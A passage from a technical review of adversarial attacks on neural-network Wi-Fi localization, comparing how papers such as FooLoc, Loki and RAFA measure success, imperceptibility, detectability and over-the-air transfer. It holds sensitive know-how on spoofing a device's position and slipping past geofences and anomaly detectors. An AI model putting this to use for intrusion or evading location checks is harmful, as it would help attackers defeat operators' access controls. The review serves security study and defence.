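Whether an attack succeeds can depend on whether its effect is measured from the true position or from the unattacked estimate. Suppose the network places a device 2 m east of its true position, and the attack moves the estimate 2 m west. The estimate is now exactly right. In general, if the original error is $e$ and the shift is $s$, the new error can be anything from $|s - e|$ to $s + e$. The choice of reference point matters little when the network is accurate. On the outdoor data of Huang and colleagues, the median error was about 4 m but the mean was 23 m, so a few unattacked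 estimates must be very far off. Pushing those away from where they started could bring them closer to the truth.

Huang and colleagues use the network's unattacked estimate only to compute the attack, and report errors from the true position. Their results for a one-tap filter confirm this, since the filter changes nothing and the reported error is the network's ordinary 23 m, not zero. *Loki*, by Han, Huang and colleagues, does the reverse. Its attacker maximizes the error from the true position, but the paper reports the shift from the unattacked estimate, and counts an attack as successful if the shift exceeds a threshold based on the size of the room. The attacker moves an ordinary object in the room, such as a vase, by up to 10 cm, without altering the signal or the stored data. A simulation of how radio waves bounce around the room shows where to move it.

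With a fixed threshold for each room, a random answer's chance of success varies widely between rooms. The last column assumes that the estimate is in the middle of the room before the attack and uniformly random after it.

| Room in the Loki tests | Size | Threshold | Random estimates that would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting room | 3.53 by 2.85 m | 1.5 m | 31% |
| Corridor | 31.14 by 2.65 m | 2 m | 88% |
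| Classroom | 9.46 by 7.8 m | 2.5 m | 73% |
| Laboratory | 10.79 by 5.59 m | 2.5 m | 67% |

Loki's average success rate over the four rooms and four networks was 84.5%, which would be impressive in the meeting room but unremarkable in the corridor. A threshold proportional to the room's length would make success harder to achieve in the corridor, but no single rule suits both a long, narrow room and a small, square one.

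Han and colleagues also tried a targeted attack, against a network that chooses among surveyed spots, and report a success rate of 75.2%. That is close to FooLoc's 73%, but the two rates may not measure the same thing. The Loki paper's only stated condition for success is a shift above the threshold, which an estimate that moved 3 m in the wrong direction would meet.

### Neighboring spots and the edge of the map

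When a network treats each surveyed spot as a class, the tolerance is implicit in the spacing of the spots. Wang and colleagues point this out for AdvLoc, whose training spots were 1.8 m apart. A device in use usually stands between two spots, A and B. If the test data carry the label A, a prediction of B counts as an error, which they consider unfair. Suppose the device is 0.85 m from A and 0.95 m from B. An attack that changes the answer from A to B adds only 10 cm of error, but it counts as a full success, just like an attack that moves the answer to the far end of the corridor. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured errors in meters.

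A network that averages a probability map cannot place a device outside the area its grid spans, so the error cannot exceed the distance from the device to the farthest corner. On the outdoor data of Huang and colleagues, the maximum error was about 600 m. Their indoor data came from an area of 4.2 by 2.9 m, where the maximum is about 2.55 m for a device in the center and 5.1 m for one in a corner. No attack on the central device could reach a $d_{min}$ of 2.6 m, so a threshold from FooLoc's meeting room would be useless there.

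Huang and colleagues use this cap to explain why their indoor errors stopped growing once the filter had eight taps, but the errors stopped well below the cap. Eight random taps raised the mean error from about 8 cm to 63 cm, and the white-box attack added only another 5 or 6 cm. If the devices were spread evenly over the area, always guessing the center of the room would give a mean error of about 1.4 m, about twice the error under attack. The attacked network could therefore still roughly locate the device. One likely reason is that a single-antenna device cannot change the phase differences between the receiver's antennas, which depend on the direction of the signal.

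The same thing happens outdoors, where the errors are much larger. Huang and colleagues colored each estimate by the device's true position, and the colors still formed an ordered pattern under their strongest attack. They conclude that the attack prevents precise localization but the estimates still capture positions fairly accurately on a larger scale. An average error in meters does not show whether this pattern survives. An attack that shifted every estimate 100 m north would produce an average error of 100 m, but anyone who noticed the shift could subtract it.

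Averaging also makes some targets harder to reach than others. If the attacker moves 75% of the probability to a target in the corner of the map and 25% stays on a spot 4 m away, the estimate lands 1 m from the target, outside a tolerance of 0.75 m. For a target in the middle of the map, leftover probability on opposite sides can cancel out. An attacker could even place the estimate on a target with no probability by putting half the probability on each side of it. If a network instead reports the brightest pixel, like that of Mitchell and colleagues, its answer can jump across the map as soon as another pixel becomes slightly brighter.

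### Goals that are neither one spot nor anywhere else

The intruder in the car park needs the estimate to fall within a region, anywhere inside the building. An untargeted success isn't enough, since it might move the estimate to another part of the car park, and a targeted one is stricter than necessary because it requires a particular point, such as one desk.

FooLoc's two conditions are both special cases of this. Let $R$ be the region where the attacker wants the estimate to fall, and let $s_R(\mathbf{x})$ be the distance from a point $\mathbf{x}$ to the edge of $R$, counted as positive outside the region and negative inside. The attacker then minimizes

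$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_R(f(\hat{x})) + m\big]^+$$

where $m$ is an optional safety margin, the distance inside the edge at which the attacker wants the estimate to lie. If $R$ is the disc around $\mathbf{q}$ and $m = 0$, this is FooLoc's targeted term. If $R$ is everything outside the disc around $\mathbf{p}$, it is the untargeted term. If $R$ is the floor plan of the building, it is an attack on the geofence. A thief who carries a tracked device out of a storeroom would use the storeroom as $R$, so that the system goes on placing the device where it should be.

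One of the threats that Xiao and colleagues describe does not fit even this form. In a Sybil attack, one device poses as many, and an access point can detect it by noticing that they are all in the same place. The attacker needs location estimates that are far from one another, whatever their distance from the true location. If the estimates for ten false identities all shift 3 m in the same direction, each may count as an untargeted success, but the access point will still detect the attack because the estimates are in the same place.

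The field's general vocabulary doesn't settle which of these goals a researcher should test. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, which sorts attackers' goals by the system property they try to violate. Its index lists evasion, the usual name for attacks on the input of a trained model, under violations of integrity. The report does not divide evasion into targeted and untargeted attacks, and it uses the word "targeted" only for poisoning, which means tampering with a model before or during training. But one example in its introduction, altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes, is close to a region goal, because any position in the wrong lane is dangerous.

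Xiao and colleagues name geofencing as a threat but did not test a region goal. Their attacker always stood among the surveyed spots, and success always meant moving the estimate into or out of a disc. A test of the geofence would need a network that can also place a device outside the permitted area. The last layer of FooLoc's networks confines the estimate to a rectangle. If that rectangle covered only the permitted area, the access point would admit everyone, even without an attack.

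Such a test would also need two baselines, which are the region's share of the map and how often the system lets in an outsider who does nothing. If the map covers an office floor and a car park of the same size, a random estimate falls inside the office half the time. An outsider standing just beyond the wall could be let in quite often without any attack. FooLoc's untargeted attacks moved the estimate a median of about 3.4 m from the true spot, which could be enough for an attacker right next to the building. For an attacker parked 20 m away, neither FooLoc's targeted nor its untargeted success rate is much help in estimating the chance of getting in.

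## What imperceptible means for a radio signal

Nobody looks at a channel table before it reaches the network, so "imperceptible" can't mean the same thing for radio as it does for photographs. The people who might notice an attack are the operators, through the receiver's error counts or software that checks the measurements. They can't compare the altered table with the unaltered one, because the receiver only measures the altered one.

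Imperceptibility matters more to some attackers than to others. An intruder with a laptop in the car park has to go unnoticed, because the operator of the access point can refuse the laptop as soon as its position looks false. A phone user who wants to avoid tracking loses little if the operator realizes that the position is wrong, as long as the phone stays connected.

Researchers have called a perturbation "imperceptible" when plots of the original and altered signals look alike, when the perturbation is small and smooth, when the radio link still works, or when the altered signal passes a statistical test for natural signals. A perturbation can meet one of these criteria and fail another.

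### The plotted data look alike

Wang and colleagues plotted AdvLoc's CSI tensors and judged them by eye. They found changes made with the fast gradient sign method invisible below $\epsilon = 0.4$ and obvious above 0.5. By that standard, the changes that did the most damage to ResNet-18 were visible, since they were made at $\epsilon = 1$. The plain three-layer network failed while the changes were still hard to see, with its laboratory accuracy below 0.1 by $\epsilon = 0.4$.

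Whether a change to a signal looks imperceptible also depends on which quantity you plot. *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, 2019) plots 50 samples of one signal before and after an attack on a network that recognizes modulation. The real and imaginary parts of the complex samples hardly change, but the change in their amplitude is more pronounced.

Xiao and colleagues also rely on plots. The altered CSI curves keep the main rises and falls of the originals, although targeted attacks produce more sudden changes than untargeted ones. But an altered curve looks very unlike the genuine curves from the target spot. In that example, the network still placed 99.6% of the altered measurements within 0.75 m of the target. The access point's operator has survey measurements from the target spot but no unaltered measurement from the attacker's location, so the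 operator can compare the altered curve only with the target's genuine curves, where the difference is visible.

### The change is small and smooth

The usual measure of size is the perturbation-to-signal ratio. Xiao and colleagues compute it from the CSI amplitudes without the attack, $X$, and with it, $\hat{X}$:

$$\text{PSR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|\hat{X} - X\|_2}{\|X\|_2}$$

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, write it as $10 \log_{10}(P_v/P_x)$, where $P_v$ is the power of the perturbation and $P_x$ is the power of the signal. The two formulas give the same number because power is proportional to the square of the norm, and the logarithm of a number's square is twice the logarithm of the number.

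FooLoc's average PSR in the meeting room was about −19 dB. Since $10^{-19/20} \approx 0.11$, the perturbation's norm was about 11% of the signal's, and its power was about 1.3% of the signal's. In the corridor tests, the mean PSR was below −17.5 dB, which corresponds to a norm below about 13% of the signal's.

These low values follow largely from how Xiao and colleagues set up the search for the scaling factors $\gamma_k$. They solve

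$$\text{minimize } \mathcal{J}(\gamma) + \beta \|\Delta\gamma\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\gamma - 1\|_\infty < \delta_{max}$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is the objective that pulls the estimate towards the target or away from the truth. They chose $\delta_{max} = 0.15$ by experiment, so every factor lies between 0.85 and 1.15. No amplitude can then change by more than 15% of itself, and the PSR cannot exceed $20 \log_{10} 0.15 \approx -16.5$ dB, whatever the channel and the network. At −19 dB, the attack used about three-quarters of the change it was allowed.

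A random perturbation under the same bound is smaller. Factors drawn uniformly between 0.85 and 1.15 differ from 1 by $0.15/\sqrt{3}$, or 8.7%, in root mean square, which gives a PSR of about −21 dB. Xiao and colleagues compared FooLoc with random factors under bounds of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45, in a test where the attacker did not know the network. By the same calculation, random factors under the 0.45 bound have a PSR of about −12 dB. FooLoc used a much smaller perturbation than these, yet did better against one network and about as well against the other.

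The term $\|\Delta\gamma\|_2$ measures smoothness, where $\Delta\gamma$ is the list of differences between neighboring factors, $\gamma_k - \gamma_{k-1}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the search penalizes those differences. The term is zero if all the factors are equal, but such an attack only rescales the table without changing its shape. The attacker needs some variation across the band, and the penalty favors gradual variation.

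To keep the search within the limit $\delta_{max}$ without projecting after each step, Xiao and colleagues write each factor as

$$\gamma_k = 1 + \delta_{max} \tanh(\xi_k)$$

and search over $\xi_k$, which can be any real number. Since $\tanh$ always lies between −1 and 1, the factor can't leave its range. For $\xi_k = 0$ it is 1, for $\xi_k = 1$ it is 1.114, and for $\xi_k = -2$ it is 0.855. The closer a factor gets to the limit, the less a further step in $\xi_k$ moves it. The Carlini–Wagner attack uses the same function to keep pixels between 0 and 1.

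In the 2016 survey by Wang, Gao and colleagues, the standard deviation of most CSI amplitudes was below a tenth of the average. FooLoc's 11% change is therefore about as large as ordinary fluctuation in a single packet. Over many packets, the change is easier to separate from the fluctuation. If the fluctuations are independent, averaging 100 packets reduces a 10% fluctuation to 1%, while the attacker's 11% change stays because the device keeps using the same factors. The receiver would still need a reference for that spot. A laptop that connects normally for an hour and then starts the attack without moving would supply one.

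### The link still works

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller found no definition of an imperceptible radio perturbation in the literature of 2019 and proposed one. For communication signals, they count a deformation of the waveform as imperceptible if the receiver can filter it out, for instance with error-correcting codes, so that the bit-error rate stays close to that of legitimate signals. Under this definition, the size of the perturbation matters only through its effect on the message.

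Huang and colleagues take a similar position. Their filter multiplies the channel $h_k$ on each subcarrier by $p_k$, and they measure its cost by the average rate the link could carry:

$$R = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{k \in \Omega} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{|h_k p_k|^2 E_s}{N_0}\right)$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of subcarriers that carry data, $E_s$ is the symbol power and $N_0$ is the noise power. With several receive antennas, $|h_k|^2$ becomes a sum over antennas. If the transmit power is fixed, the attacker can protect the rate by adding $\lambda R$ to the objective, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between rate and positioning error.

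Indoors, the eight-tap filter causes position errors of more than 50 cm and lowers the rate from 3.27 to about 3 bits per subcarrier, a loss of 8%. Moving the device about a tenth farther away in open space would lower the rate by roughly the same amount, because it would weaken the signal by about 0.9 dB. Huang and colleagues think users are unlikely to notice, especially as automatic retransmission hides small losses, but an operator who counts retransmissions could still see them rise. Huang and colleagues could not study the rate outdoors, where the position errors were far larger, because the outdoor data lacked reliable signal-to-noise figures.

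An attack can be imperceptible by one measure, the data rate or the PSR, and perceptible by the other. The table shows four sets of factors applied to a channel that is equally strong on all 56 subcarriers, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. The PSR here includes changes in phase as well as amplitude.

| Factors | PSR | Smoothness term | Loss of rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 on the lower half of the band, 0.9 on the upper half | −20 dB | 0.20 | under 1% |
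| 1.1 and 0.9 on alternate subcarriers | −20 dB | 1.48 | under 1% |
| 1.26 on the lower half, 0.63 on the upper half | −9.9 dB | 0.63 | 7% |
| −1 on every subcarrier | +6 dB | 0 | none |

The first two rows have the same PSR and degrade the link by the same small amount, but the alternating pattern is about seven times rougher. In the third row, the link loses 7% of its rate while the amplitudes change by about 32%, nearly three times FooLoc's figure. The last row shifts every phase by half a cycle. Its PSR is very large, but a shift common to all phases also occurs in packets that have not been attacked, and Huang and colleagues' main system discards it.

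Huang and colleagues don't require the altered CSI to stay close to the original. With eight taps of random phase, the factor on each subcarrier is the sum of eight complex numbers with random phases. Its mean squared amplitude is 1 and its mean amplitude is about 0.89, so the mean squared change in amplitude is about $2 - 2 \times 0.89 \approx 0.23$. This is a PSR of roughly −6 dB on the amplitudes alone, or a root-mean-square change of nearly half the original amplitude. Such a perturbation passes the data-rate test but far exceeds FooLoc's size limit.

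In *Sec5GLoc*, Alla and Loscri (2025) set a similarly loose limit for attacks on 5G positioning. They allow perturbations that are bounded "but not necessarily small". They reason that very strong interference would trigger alarms or visibly degrade communication.

### The signal looks natural to a statistical test

A receiver's operator can also ask whether a batch of CSI tables looks like the tables the receiver normally measures. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes give their simulated attacker a reason to pass such a test. They take $m$ clean tables $x_i$ and the altered versions $y_i$, and compute the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

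$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \big[k(x_i, x_j) + k(y_i, y_j)\big] - \frac{2}{m^2} \sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

The function $k$ is close to 1 for two similar tables and close to 0 for two very different ones. The first sum measures how similar the tables are within each group, and the second measures how similar they are between the groups. If the altered tables are distributed like the clean ones, the sums nearly cancel and the result is near zero.

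Gopalakrishnan and Hailes add this quantity to the attack as a penalty with a weight of 0.05, and they also limit how the perturbation may vary over frequency, time and antennas. The penalty discourages unnatural tables but does not forbid them. They argue that unrealistic CSI would be easy to detect, but they did not run a detector on the altered data. The data came from activity recognition and identification.

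A second neural network can also learn to test whether a perturbation is imperceptible. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies several attackers who each target one receiver in a system whose transmitter and receivers are neural networks trained together. A generator network produces the perturbing signals and learns to mislead a discriminator network, which learns to tell attacked received signals from clean ones. This shows whether the attacker can evade a detector trained alongside the attack, but an operator with a different detector might do better.

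Their other criterion for undetectability is harder to justify. Each attacker's signal also leaks to receivers that other attackers are targeting, and Jiang and colleagues worry that the accumulated leakage will give them all away. They therefore adjust the transmit powers to maximize, across the receivers, the product of the ratios

$$\frac{\text{power of the intended attack}}{\text{power of the leakage} + \text{noise}}$$

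The ratio rises when the leakage falls, but also when the intended attack gets stronger. A receiver operator looking for any unexpected power would detect the stronger attack more easily.

### What detectors have caught

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller did run detectors. In their scenario, a jammer uses a neural network to find signals with a certain modulation, and a transmitter disguises its signals to escape. They take the jammer's side and look for the disguise. Their first detector uses the peak-to-average power ratio, the strongest power in a stretch of signal divided by its mean power. Each modulation has a typical range of values, and weakening the whole signal doesn't change the ratio. The second uses the entropy of the network's output,

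$$H(x) = -\sum_i p_i(x) \log p_i(x)$$

which is low when the network is sure of one class and high when it spreads the probabilities $p_i$ over several.

For both detectors, they collected values from clean and altered signals and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Its p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same distribution. The signals used four modulations, BPSK, QPSK, 8-PSK and 16-QAM, which carry one to four bits per symbol.

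With groups of 200 signals, the p-values for the power ratio were below 0.0001 for the first three modulations and 0.014 for 16-QAM. With groups of 50, the p-value for 16-QAM was 0.24, too high to distinguish the altered signals from clean ones. Groups of 50 were also prone to false alarms. Comparing two such groups of clean BPSK signals gave a p-value of 0.0044, which counts as an attack at the usual 1% threshold. The entropy test separated clean from altered signals more clearly, with p-values close to zero even for groups of 50.

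Neither detector applies directly to localization. A position has no typical peak-to-average ratio, and FooLoc's networks output coordinates, which have no entropy. The entropy test could be applied to AdvLoc or to a probability map. Testing packets in groups should also work, since a device usually sends many packets from one place.

*Securing WiFi Fingerprint-based Indoor Localization Systems from Malicious Access Points* (2025), by Shifat, Ela and Jahan, tests a way for a localization server to detect access points that have started to give false readings. A phone measures signal strengths from 40 access points, and the server stores each query under the position it predicted and compares it with the original survey there. The server flags an access point if its readings at any position vary too much, or if its average reading has shifted by more than a threshold at every position. Detection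 accuracy was above 95% for each type of attack.

These attacks falsify an access point's readings outright, for instance by setting them to a constant, and the thresholds are suited to detecting that. On the scale that Shifat and colleagues use, the variance threshold corresponds to a standard deviation of about 30 dB. FooLoc's perturbation multiplies the signal by a factor between 0.85 and 1.15, which changes the received strength by at most 1.4 dB. The threshold for a shift in the average is much lower, about 0.7 dB, but the shift has to appear at every position, and one dishonest device alters only its own signal. Even if an operator adapted both tests to readings of the device's transmissions, FooLoc's perturbation would probably pass.

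A check on individual measurements might do better against the intruder in the car park. *FPNet* (2026) uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. Trained on CSI from the surveyed area, it rebuilds familiar CSI well and unfamiliar CSI badly, so a large error marks a measurement as anomalous. The check is meant for honest users who walk into places the survey did not cover. An intruder outside the building is also in such a place, and their CSI may look unfamiliar before they alter anything. An attack that changes it by only 11% would leave most of that unfamiliarity, so a small perturbation could make this attacker easier to detect. FooLoc's tests did not include such an attacker.

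Alla and Loscri's system reduces the influence of suspicious signals instead of raising an alarm. Several fixed receivers measure the same device, and the network learns to give less weight to a receiver whose data don't fit with the rest. In simulated attacks on the most influential receiver, the mean error rose only from 0.58 m to about 0.81 m. A device that alters its own transmission is a different problem, because a single-antenna device applies the same factors to the signal that every receiver measures, so no one receiver may stand out.

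None of this shows that a low PSR keeps an attack on a localization network from being detected. Xiao and colleagues treat about −19 dB as evidence of imperceptibility and describe earlier random perturbations as easy to detect because they are not smooth, but they did not run a detector on either. The closest evidence, from Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller, suggests that an attack with a low PSR can still be detected. Their attack changed the real and imaginary parts of each sample by 0.1, which gives a perturbation power of 0.02. If the signals had an average power of 1, the PSR was −17 dB, close to FooLoc's in the corridor, and 200 signals were enough to detect the attack for all four modulations at a 5% threshold. A direct test for localization would measure how often a detector flags attacks at several PSRs and how often it flags honest devices.

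## Whether attacks on stored data predict attacks through the air

Most large tests of radio networks alter stored measurements, and researchers disagree about how well such tests predict what an attacker with a real antenna can do. Xiao and colleagues call additive perturbations infeasible over the air, because a device can only scale its own pilots. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes, who add numbers to stored CSI, reply that scaling $x$ by $\alpha$ is the same as adding $(\alpha - 1)x$, so additive attacks include all multiplicative ones. They conclude that the success rate of the additive attack is an upper bound on the damage a radio attacker can do.

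Xiao and colleagues are right that a device cannot transmit most additive changes, and Gopalakrishnan and Hailes are right that every change a device can transmit equals some additive change. The word "infeasible" is too broad for attackers in general, since a second transmitter does add to the channel estimate. They disagree about what can be inferred from a success rate for all additive changes about the few that a radio can produce.

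Security researchers describe this as the difference between feature-space and problem-space attacks. A feature-space attack changes the numbers that the model reads. A problem-space attack changes something in the world, such as a transmission or the position of a vase, which the receiver then turns into numbers. The beamforming attack of Ezemaduka and Abouzeid is clearly a problem-space attack, since every sensor correctly reports the power that reached it.

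### Which attackers the bound covers

The superset argument holds only for changes within the size budget. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes's budgets run from 1% of the signal's norm at 40 dB to 56% at 5 dB, and many radio attacks are larger than that:

| Attack | Norm relative to the signal | PSR | Budgets large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| FooLoc at its limit | 15% | −16.5 dB | 10 and 5 dB |
| RAFA on FIRE | 22% | −13.3 dB | 10 and 5 dB |
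| RAFA on DLoc | 72% | −2.9 dB | none |
| Pilots tripled on a quarter of the subcarriers | 100% | 0 dB | none |
| Filter with eight random taps | about 141% | about +3 dB | none |

The RAFA rows use the average power ratios that Liu and colleagues report. The fourth row assumes equally strong subcarriers and uses a factor that Li and colleagues allow. The last row describes the random filter of Huang and colleagues and includes phase changes. For a network that uses only amplitudes, the filter's PSR is about −6 dB, which fits within the 5 dB budget.

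A phone user who wants privacy does not need to keep the CSI close to the original, and neither does Ezemaduka and Abouzeid's violator. A success rate at 5 dB is therefore not an upper bound on what these attackers can do.

Even a small attack can exceed the budget, depending on where the tester measures it. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes normalize the amplitudes by subtracting each subcarrier's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a subcarrier has a mean amplitude of 10 and a standard deviation of 1. A FooLoc factor of 1.15 raises an amplitude of 10 to 11.5, which moves the normalized value from 0 to 1.5. Typical normalized values are about 1 in size, so if the budget applies to the normalized data, this 15% change to the transmission is larger than the typical input and exceeds even the 5 dB budget. A $\delta$ added to the normalized data can still reproduce the attack, but it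 is not small and no longer equals $(\alpha - 1)$ times the network's input.

A bound can also be too loose to be useful. When a network fails the test, there may still be no radio signal that could produce the $\delta$ that fooled it. With a 40 dB budget, attacks on activity recognition succeeded only 3.0% of the time on one dataset, but that budget excludes known attacks such as FooLoc, whose average change is about eleven times too large for it. A 10 dB budget does include FooLoc, but the success rate was 58.9%, which is too high to be reassuring.

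### The benchmark and its physical constraints

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes ran every attack twice, once limiting only the size of the perturbation and once adding constraints meant to imitate a radio channel. They tested five networks: a multilayer perceptron, the small convolutional network LeNet, ResNet-18, a recurrent network that reads the signal forward and backward in time (BiLSTM), and the transformer TimeSformer.

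The four datasets come from two collections. The NTU-Fi data, recorded in a laboratory, has 1,200 samples of six activities and 840 samples for identifying 14 people. Each NTU-Fi sample covers three antennas, 114 subcarriers and 250 time points. The CSI-Bench data comes from consumer devices in everyday surroundings, with 22,636 samples of five activities and 11,485 samples from five people. No network in the benchmark outputs a position.

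The constraints reshape the perturbation after each step of the search:

1. *Frequency.* A matrix $C$ spreads each change over neighboring subcarriers. In one version its entries are $C_{ij} = \exp\left(-(2\pi\tau_{rms}|f_i - f_j|)^2\right)$, where $\tau_{rms}$ measures how far the echoes spread in time.
2. *Time.* A moving average with Gaussian weights removes changes faster than the channel could plausibly vary.
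3. *Antennas.* The method estimates how the antennas' readings vary together in clean data and gives the perturbation a similar correlation.
4. *Size.* If the result exceeds the budget, the method scales it down.

White-box and transfer attacks also include the MMD penalty for unnatural tables.

The first step restricts the attacker considerably. If the echoes spread over 50 nanoseconds and the subcarriers are 312.5 kHz apart, as in ordinary Wi-Fi, an attacker who tries to change one subcarrier also changes its neighbor by 99% as much and a subcarrier ten places away by 38% as much. A perturbation that raises one subcarrier, lowers the next, and so on therefore almost disappears.

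The table gives average success rates in percent, first without the constraints and then with them. The white-box and transfer rates are averages over all networks and budgets, while the universal perturbations used only the 10 dB budget.

| Attack | Activity, NTU-Fi | Activity, CSI-Bench | Identity, NTU-Fi | Identity, CSI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5 → 27.1 | 75.4 → 19.3 | 8.2 → 7.0 | 2.2 → 5.4 |
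| Transfer from another network | 8.8 → 3.5 | 14.4 → 5.0 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| Universal | 59.1 → 30.3 | 72.3 → 20.5 | 0.6 → 0.1 | 10.9 → 0.1 |

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes combine constrained and unconstrained runs in the rate they give for each budget, such as 58.9% at 10 dB. These rates are therefore lower than the unconstrained rates needed for an upper bound.

For activity recognition, the constraints removed between about half and three-quarters of the white-box successes. Without constraints, the attack succeeded 98.4% of the time against BiLSTM on the CSI-Bench activities and 96.9% of the time against LeNet on the NTU-Fi activities. With constraints, the rates fell to 30.3% and 51.2%, respectively. Because the datasets differ, these results do not rank the two networks, but they show that networks with nearly equal unconstrained rates can have very different constrained rates.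 An operator who picks a network by its unconstrained rate could therefore pick the one more vulnerable to constrained attacks.

Results from one stored-data test do not predict results from another well either. Yin and colleagues report a black-box success rate of 95.6% on stored gesture data, while the benchmark's transfer attacks averaged 14.4% at best. The tasks, budgets and black-box methods all differ, so a single stored-data success rate means little without those details.

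### A smaller set with a higher success rate

For identity on CSI-Bench, the constraints raised the white-box rate from 2.2% to 5.4%. This should be impossible if both searches found the best perturbation, because the last step keeps every constrained perturbation within the same size budget, so the unconstrained attacker could have used any of them.

The rates vary widely between networks and budgets, with standard deviations of 6.6 and 11.7 points, but that variation does not explain the rise. For each network, budget and sample, every perturbation allowed in the constrained search is also allowed in the unconstrained one. If the average rose on the same samples, then in at least one setting the unconstrained search missed perturbations that the constrained search found.

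The universal attack's results also suggest that the white-box search was weak. At 10 dB, the unconstrained universal perturbation succeeded 10.9% of the time on this task. The white-box attack averaged 1.4% at that budget across constrained and unconstrained runs, so its unconstrained rate was at most 2.8%. An attacker who can fit a perturbation to each sample should do at least as well as one who must use the same perturbation for all samples. Part of the gap may arise because the universal attack sets its budget by the average signal, which allows larger perturbations relative to weak signals.

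One likely explanation is that the unconstrained search stopped at poor local solutions, while smoothing pushed the constrained search towards broad patterns that these networks respond to. An easy check would be to start the unconstrained search from the constrained solution, or to count a sample as fooled if either search succeeds.

This weakens the claim to an upper bound. The true maximum success rate over all $\delta$ in the budget is an upper bound for attacks of that size, but a gradient search finds only some of the successful attacks, so the rate it gives is at or below that maximum. Only a proof that no $\delta$ in the budget works would establish the bound. The low rates for identity would reassure an operator most, but they come from the task where the search demonstrably missed successful attacks.

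The drops for activity recognition are uncertain for the same reason. The constraint step is not strictly a projection, because it changes even a perturbation that is already smooth, which a projection would leave alone. Some of the drop from 75.4% to 19.3% may therefore come from a hampered search, and some may come from the penalty for unnatural tables, which makes the attack less successful in exchange for making it harder to notice.

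The constrained set also differs from the set of changes a device can make. A single-antenna device can scale alternate subcarriers by 1.1 and 0.9, but the frequency step removes that pattern. The antenna step does not force all receive antennas to share one factor, so it permits changes that such a device cannot cause. The constrained rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound for FooLoc's attacker.

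Gopalakrishnan and Hailes acknowledge much of this. They call the constraints a proxy and say they did not optimize any attack over the air, because the channel, the hardware and the CSI extraction include steps without usable gradients. They say the next step is a comparison with recorded radio attacks, including those by Li and colleagues and by the WiAdv group. They also tested only raw CSI, not systems that first compute Doppler features. Their conclusion that unconstrained tests drastically overestimate real vulnerability is stronger than their evidence supports, because they showed only that one kind of stored-data attack succeeds less often than another and did not measure any real attack.

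### What tests on localization networks add

FooLoc's targeted attacks succeeded about 73% of the time on stored measurements and 72% over the air. But the stored-data test already simulated the attack that the device would later transmit, with one factor per subcarrier shared by both antennas, so it did not test whether an additive attack on stored data predicts results over the air. The close match is also partly luck, because the two experiments used different radios, rooms, frequency bands and tolerances. The fully connected network was slightly easier to fool on stored data, while the convolutional one was easier to fool over the air.

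*The RFML Ecosystem*, a survey of machine learning for radio by Wong, Clark and colleagues (2020), distinguishes simulated data, captured data, and augmented data, which includes real recordings with synthetic changes added. A digital attack on stored data produces augmented data. The recording contains the distortions of a real link, such as timing, frequency and phase offsets, but the added perturbation has not undergone them. Wong and colleagues consider captured data necessary for testing before deployment, because simulations can leave out a distortion that matters.

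Experiments by Liu and colleagues show how much those distortions can weaken an attack. They computed a universal perturbation with an ordinary method that ignores the channel and the timing, then transmitted it against FIRE, the network that predicts channels. It reduced the data rate the link could support per unit of bandwidth by 14.5%, hardly more than the 13.1% from random noise. RAFA, which allows for both effects, reduced it by 26.9%. In simulation, an attacker who also knew each measured channel lowered the quality of FIRE's predictions by 10.97 dB, compared with RAFA's 7.77 dB at the same budget.

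Liu and colleagues tested localization only with a simulated attack on DLoc. Han and colleagues write in their survey of radio sensing security that RAFA also raises localization errors in black-box settings, but the black-box test was on FIRE, not DLoc.

The most extensive problem-space test on localization is of Loki, the object-moving attack, which a different group, also Han and colleagues, tried in four real rooms. They optimized the object's position in a digital copy of each room, where they could compute the gradient of the network's error with respect to that position. This is one way around the obstacle that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe, at least for the channel itself.

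Han and colleagues needed more than a perfect copy of the room, so they also made the search allow for small errors in object positions, material properties and hardware. With all three allowances, the median localization error was 3.89 m. It fell to 2.21 m without the allowance for position errors, 2.25 m without the one for hardware and 1.89 m without the one for materials. Removing any one allowance reduced the error by 42% to 51%, so an attack tuned to a simulation can lose about half its strength to small mismatches with the real room.

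Loki also shows that tests on stored data can underestimate an attack. RAFA's simulated attack raised DLoc's median error by 0.71 m. Loki moved an object at most 10 cm and shifted the median estimate by more than 1.95 m in every room for all four networks, including DLoc. The comparison is rough, because the two groups trained DLoc on different data and Loki's figure is the shift from the unattacked estimate, while RAFA's is an increase in error. But Loki limits how far the object moves, not how much the CSI changes, and a simulation of interference from one antenna could not have predicted its effect.

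None of these studies tested the same localization network against an unconstrained additive attack, a constrained one and an attack sent over the air, measuring the size of the change at the receiver each time. Such a test would show how loose the additive bound is for position estimates. Repeating it on several networks would show whether the bound ranks them in the same order as real attacks do.

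## What a perturbation must survive to count as robust

An attack computed in a simulated room works in the real one only if it tolerates small differences between the two. Researchers call a perturbation robust if it keeps working when conditions change. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues call a model robust if it answers correctly despite any small change an attacker makes, so a robust perturbation is evidence that the model is not robust.

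For a device that scales its pilots and wants to appear at $\mathbf{q}$, robustness is a probability:

$$R(\gamma) = \Pr_{c \sim T}\big[D(f(\gamma \odot X_c), \mathbf{q}) \leq d_{max}\big]$$

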